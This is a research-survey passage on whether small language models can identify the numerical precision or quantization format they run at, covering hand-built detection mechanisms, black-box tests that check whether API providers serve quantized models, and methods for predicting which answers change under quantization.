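Dai and Fan (2026), in *Do You Feel Dizzy?*, gave two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, the ability to identify the numerical precision they were running at. They used nine formats: 32-bit, float16, bfloat16 and six quantized formats ranging from 8 bits down to 2. When the unmodified Qwen model had to choose among the nine, it was right in 11.5% of trials, about the same as guessing, and it always picked one of the first two formats. When it could answer freely, it answered that it had no numerical precision.

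The three larger formats are especially hard to tell apart. Both developers released their models in bfloat16, so converting the weights to 32 bits changes none of their values, and converting them to float16 changes only a few tiny ones. The formats differ almost entirely in how the machine rounds during the computation. In the unmodified Qwen model, these rounding differences change the hidden states by less than 1%.

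#### A token that rounds differently in each format

Dai and Fan took an unused entry in the model's vocabulary and placed it near the start of every conversation. They chose the numbers that represent this token so that every format would round them differently. These two values, which leave out a common multiplier, show the principle:

| Intended value | 32-bit | float16 | bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|---|
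| $1 + 2^{-9} \approx 1.00195$ | Unchanged | Unchanged | 1 |
| $1 + 2^{-13} \approx 1.00012$ | Unchanged | 1 | 1 |

Other values distinguish the quantized formats. For example, a value one quarter as large as the largest in its block barely changes in the 6-bit format but changes by 1.4% of that largest value in the 4-bit format.

Dai and Fan then added an *attention head*, the part of a transformer that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, at layer 3. They set its weights by hand so that every later token draws almost entirely on the special token. The head turns the special token's tiny rounding differences into one of nine clearly separated codes. Finally, they added 256 neurons to each later layer and trained these to convert the code into an answer. The model's original weights stayed the same.

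The first version of the trained neurons learned to recognise other numerical traces in the researchers' simulation of the software, and it misreported three of the nine formats when run in the real software. The researchers fixed this by giving the model the code of a different format in half of the training examples and rewarding it for following the code.

The finished models named their format in 3,125 of 3,128 trials (99.9%) for Qwen and 3,095 of 3,128 (98.9%) for Llama. The questions were new, came in six languages and sometimes followed a long document. Accuracy on mathematics problems didn't change significantly. When the models could answer freely, they almost never named a wrong format, though Qwen named no format in about one trial in seven.

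Without the special token and the attention head, the same training reached only 61%, because the model gave nearly the same answers for the four most precise formats. But Dai and Fan tried this only once, and the adapter that Izawa and colleagues trained did distinguish 8 bits from 16, so other training might succeed without an added token.

#### Whether the reports depend on the signal

Dai and Fan tested the mechanism by changing the code without changing the text. Removing the code cut correct answers from 216 of 216 to 71 for Qwen and 58 for Llama. Some of the remaining correct answers came from the coarsest formats, which disturb the whole model enough to leave other traces. When they replaced the code with that of another format, the models named the substituted format in 86 to 87% of trials, excluding the 2-bit format, where answers didn't follow the substitution. The reports are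 grounded in Atkinson and colleagues' sense because the signal that reflects the format also causes the answer.

They also quantized the special token in one format and the rest of the model in another. The models then named either the format used for the rest of the model or a third format, and the answer often changed when the researchers repeated the training. The models had no way to indicate uncertainty.

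This matters because many downloaded files mix formats. In one popular 4-bit mix, some layers have higher precision than others. One trained Qwen model labeled this mix bfloat16, and another labeled it 4-bit. Among the files the software produces by default, only the three unquantized formats and the 8-bit one are identified reliably.

The signal also depends on the hardware and its software. The researchers trained the models for one type of processor, and accuracy fell to between 44% and 78% on three other set-ups. Training one Qwen model on the codes from two set-ups raised its accuracy to 100% on one and 97% on the other. Some formats can't be told apart on certain machines. For example, Apple's graphics software multiplies 32-bit files in half precision, so they look the same as float16.

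Dai and Fan see an advantage in that last case because a file's label records what someone configured, while the added signal depends on the arithmetic that actually runs. But they built the ability by hand, so their result shows that a model can have it, not that ordinary training produces it. They also state that the models don't know how much their precision reduces their ability.

### Checking a deployed model from outside

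A company that sells access to a model can save money by quietly serving a quantized version. Customers can test for this without asking the model about itself. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) compare a service's replies with replies from the original weights and test whether the two sets differ by more than chance. With an average of ten replies per prompt, their test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting the kinds of change they tried. In the summer of 2024, 11 of 31 commercial services for four Llama models gave replies that differed from those of Meta's weights. The test doesn't show why they differed. A company may have quantized the model, fine-tuned it or added a watermark.

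These results don't contradict the finding that the probe could barely identify a format from text, because the probe judged one reply at a time, while the statistical test pools many replies and compares them with the original model's.

Mild quantization is harder to detect. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), none of three tests reliably detected 8-bit versions of a Gemma and a Mistral model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) found that detection depended on the model and the prompt.

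Outsiders can learn more about the hardware and precision if they can see inside the model. *Hardware and Software Platform Inference* (Zhang, Foerster and colleagues, 2024) identified the type of chip with 84 to 100% accuracy, given access to the model's internals. *DiFR* (2025) uses either the tokens or the internal activations to tell harmless hardware differences from wrong quantization. Customers normally can't see activations, so the provider would have to supply them.

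An accurate self-report would need neither the original model nor a large sample of replies, but a dishonest provider could easily defeat it. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a provider might recognise questions such as "What model are you?" and send only those to the genuine model. The same trick would work for a question about precision, so tests on ordinary prompts are safer for checking a provider's honesty. A self-report would be more useful to an honest operator trying to detect an accidental change.

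### Which answers would change?

A model can correctly report that it runs in 4 bits without identifying which of its answers depend on that precision. In Blagojevich and Sunderland's measurements, about 94 to 97% of answers were the same at 4 bits as at full precision, so a warning on every answer would be wrong far more often than right. To give a useful warning, the model would have to identify the 3 to 6% of answers that change.

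The changes are partly predictable. According to *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024), quantization mostly changes an answer when the two most probable options were close. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) turns this into a formula for *reward models*, which score replies so that developers can train other models. Let $m$ be the difference between the scores of two replies at full precision, and suppose that quantization adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The chance that the preference reverses is then

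$$P(\text{reversal}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{|m|}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives 50% for a tie, 16% when the difference equals $\sigma$ and 2% when it is twice $\sigma$. Across 30 combinations of model and quantization method, 89 to 100% of reversals happened where the difference was less than $2\sigma$.

A language model could use the same rule by reporting low confidence whenever two answers are nearly tied. This would flag many of the answers that might change at another precision, without needing information about the model's own numerical format. But most of the flagged answers would stay the same. These studies also didn't test whether one model's near ties predict another model's changes equally well.

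Confidence is less helpful for facts that a model has lost. In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026) tested models on a set of factual questions before and after compression, which included quantization and removing some weights. Even mild compression made 22 to 35% of the previously correct answers wrong. This is far more than in the tests with fixed options, perhaps because the models had to recall these answers rather than choose them from a list.

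Wu and colleagues calculated confidence from the probabilities of the answer's tokens and adjusted it to match actual accuracy. The median confidence in answers that became wrong after compression was about 0.4 to 0.6. Llama-3.1-8B answered only 26% of all the questions correctly before compression, so these answers probably had above-average confidence, as expected, since questions the model could once answer tend to be easier than the rest. So a user couldn't find the lost facts by looking for unusually low confidence.

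Confidence may separate right from wrong answers about as well after quantization as before. Cacioli (2026), in *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, gave Llama-3-8B the same 3,000 trivia questions at 16 bits and at about 5 bits. The AUC for this separation ranged from 0.64 to 0.68 across four subjects at 16 bits and from 0.62 to 0.71 at about 5 bits. The subjects ranked in the same order both times, though four subjects would do so by chance one time in 24. The comparison doesn't show whether the model was less confident on the particular answers that quantization had changed.

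The most direct way to find those answers is to run both versions. *One Model, Two Precisions* (Khan and T, 2026) did this to test whether disagreement between two versions signals a mistake. It compared an 8-bit version of Qwen3-0.6B with lower-bit versions on multiple-choice questions. The best measure of disagreement predicted the 8-bit version's mistakes with an AUC of 0.684, almost the same as a measure of uncertainty taken from the 8-bit version alone (0.682). Repeating each question with the options in a different order worked better (0.732). Results from such a small model may not carry over to larger ones, but they suggest that knowing which answers depend on precision would add little to what a model's uncertainty already shows about its mistakes.

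In all of this work, researchers found the changed answers by comparing outputs or probabilities. Nobody appears to have asked a model which of its answers would change at another precision and then checked whether it was right. Izawa et al. and Dai and Fan asked only about the format or the model's condition.

The experiment would take much less compute than its equivalent for training, because researchers can run the same weights in two formats without retraining. They would have to repeat each version under identical settings to exclude answers that change even when the format doesn't. Because so few answers change, they would also need to score the predictions by AUC instead of raw accuracy. To show self-knowledge, the model would have to do better than both a simple rule based on near ties and another model that predicted the same changes.
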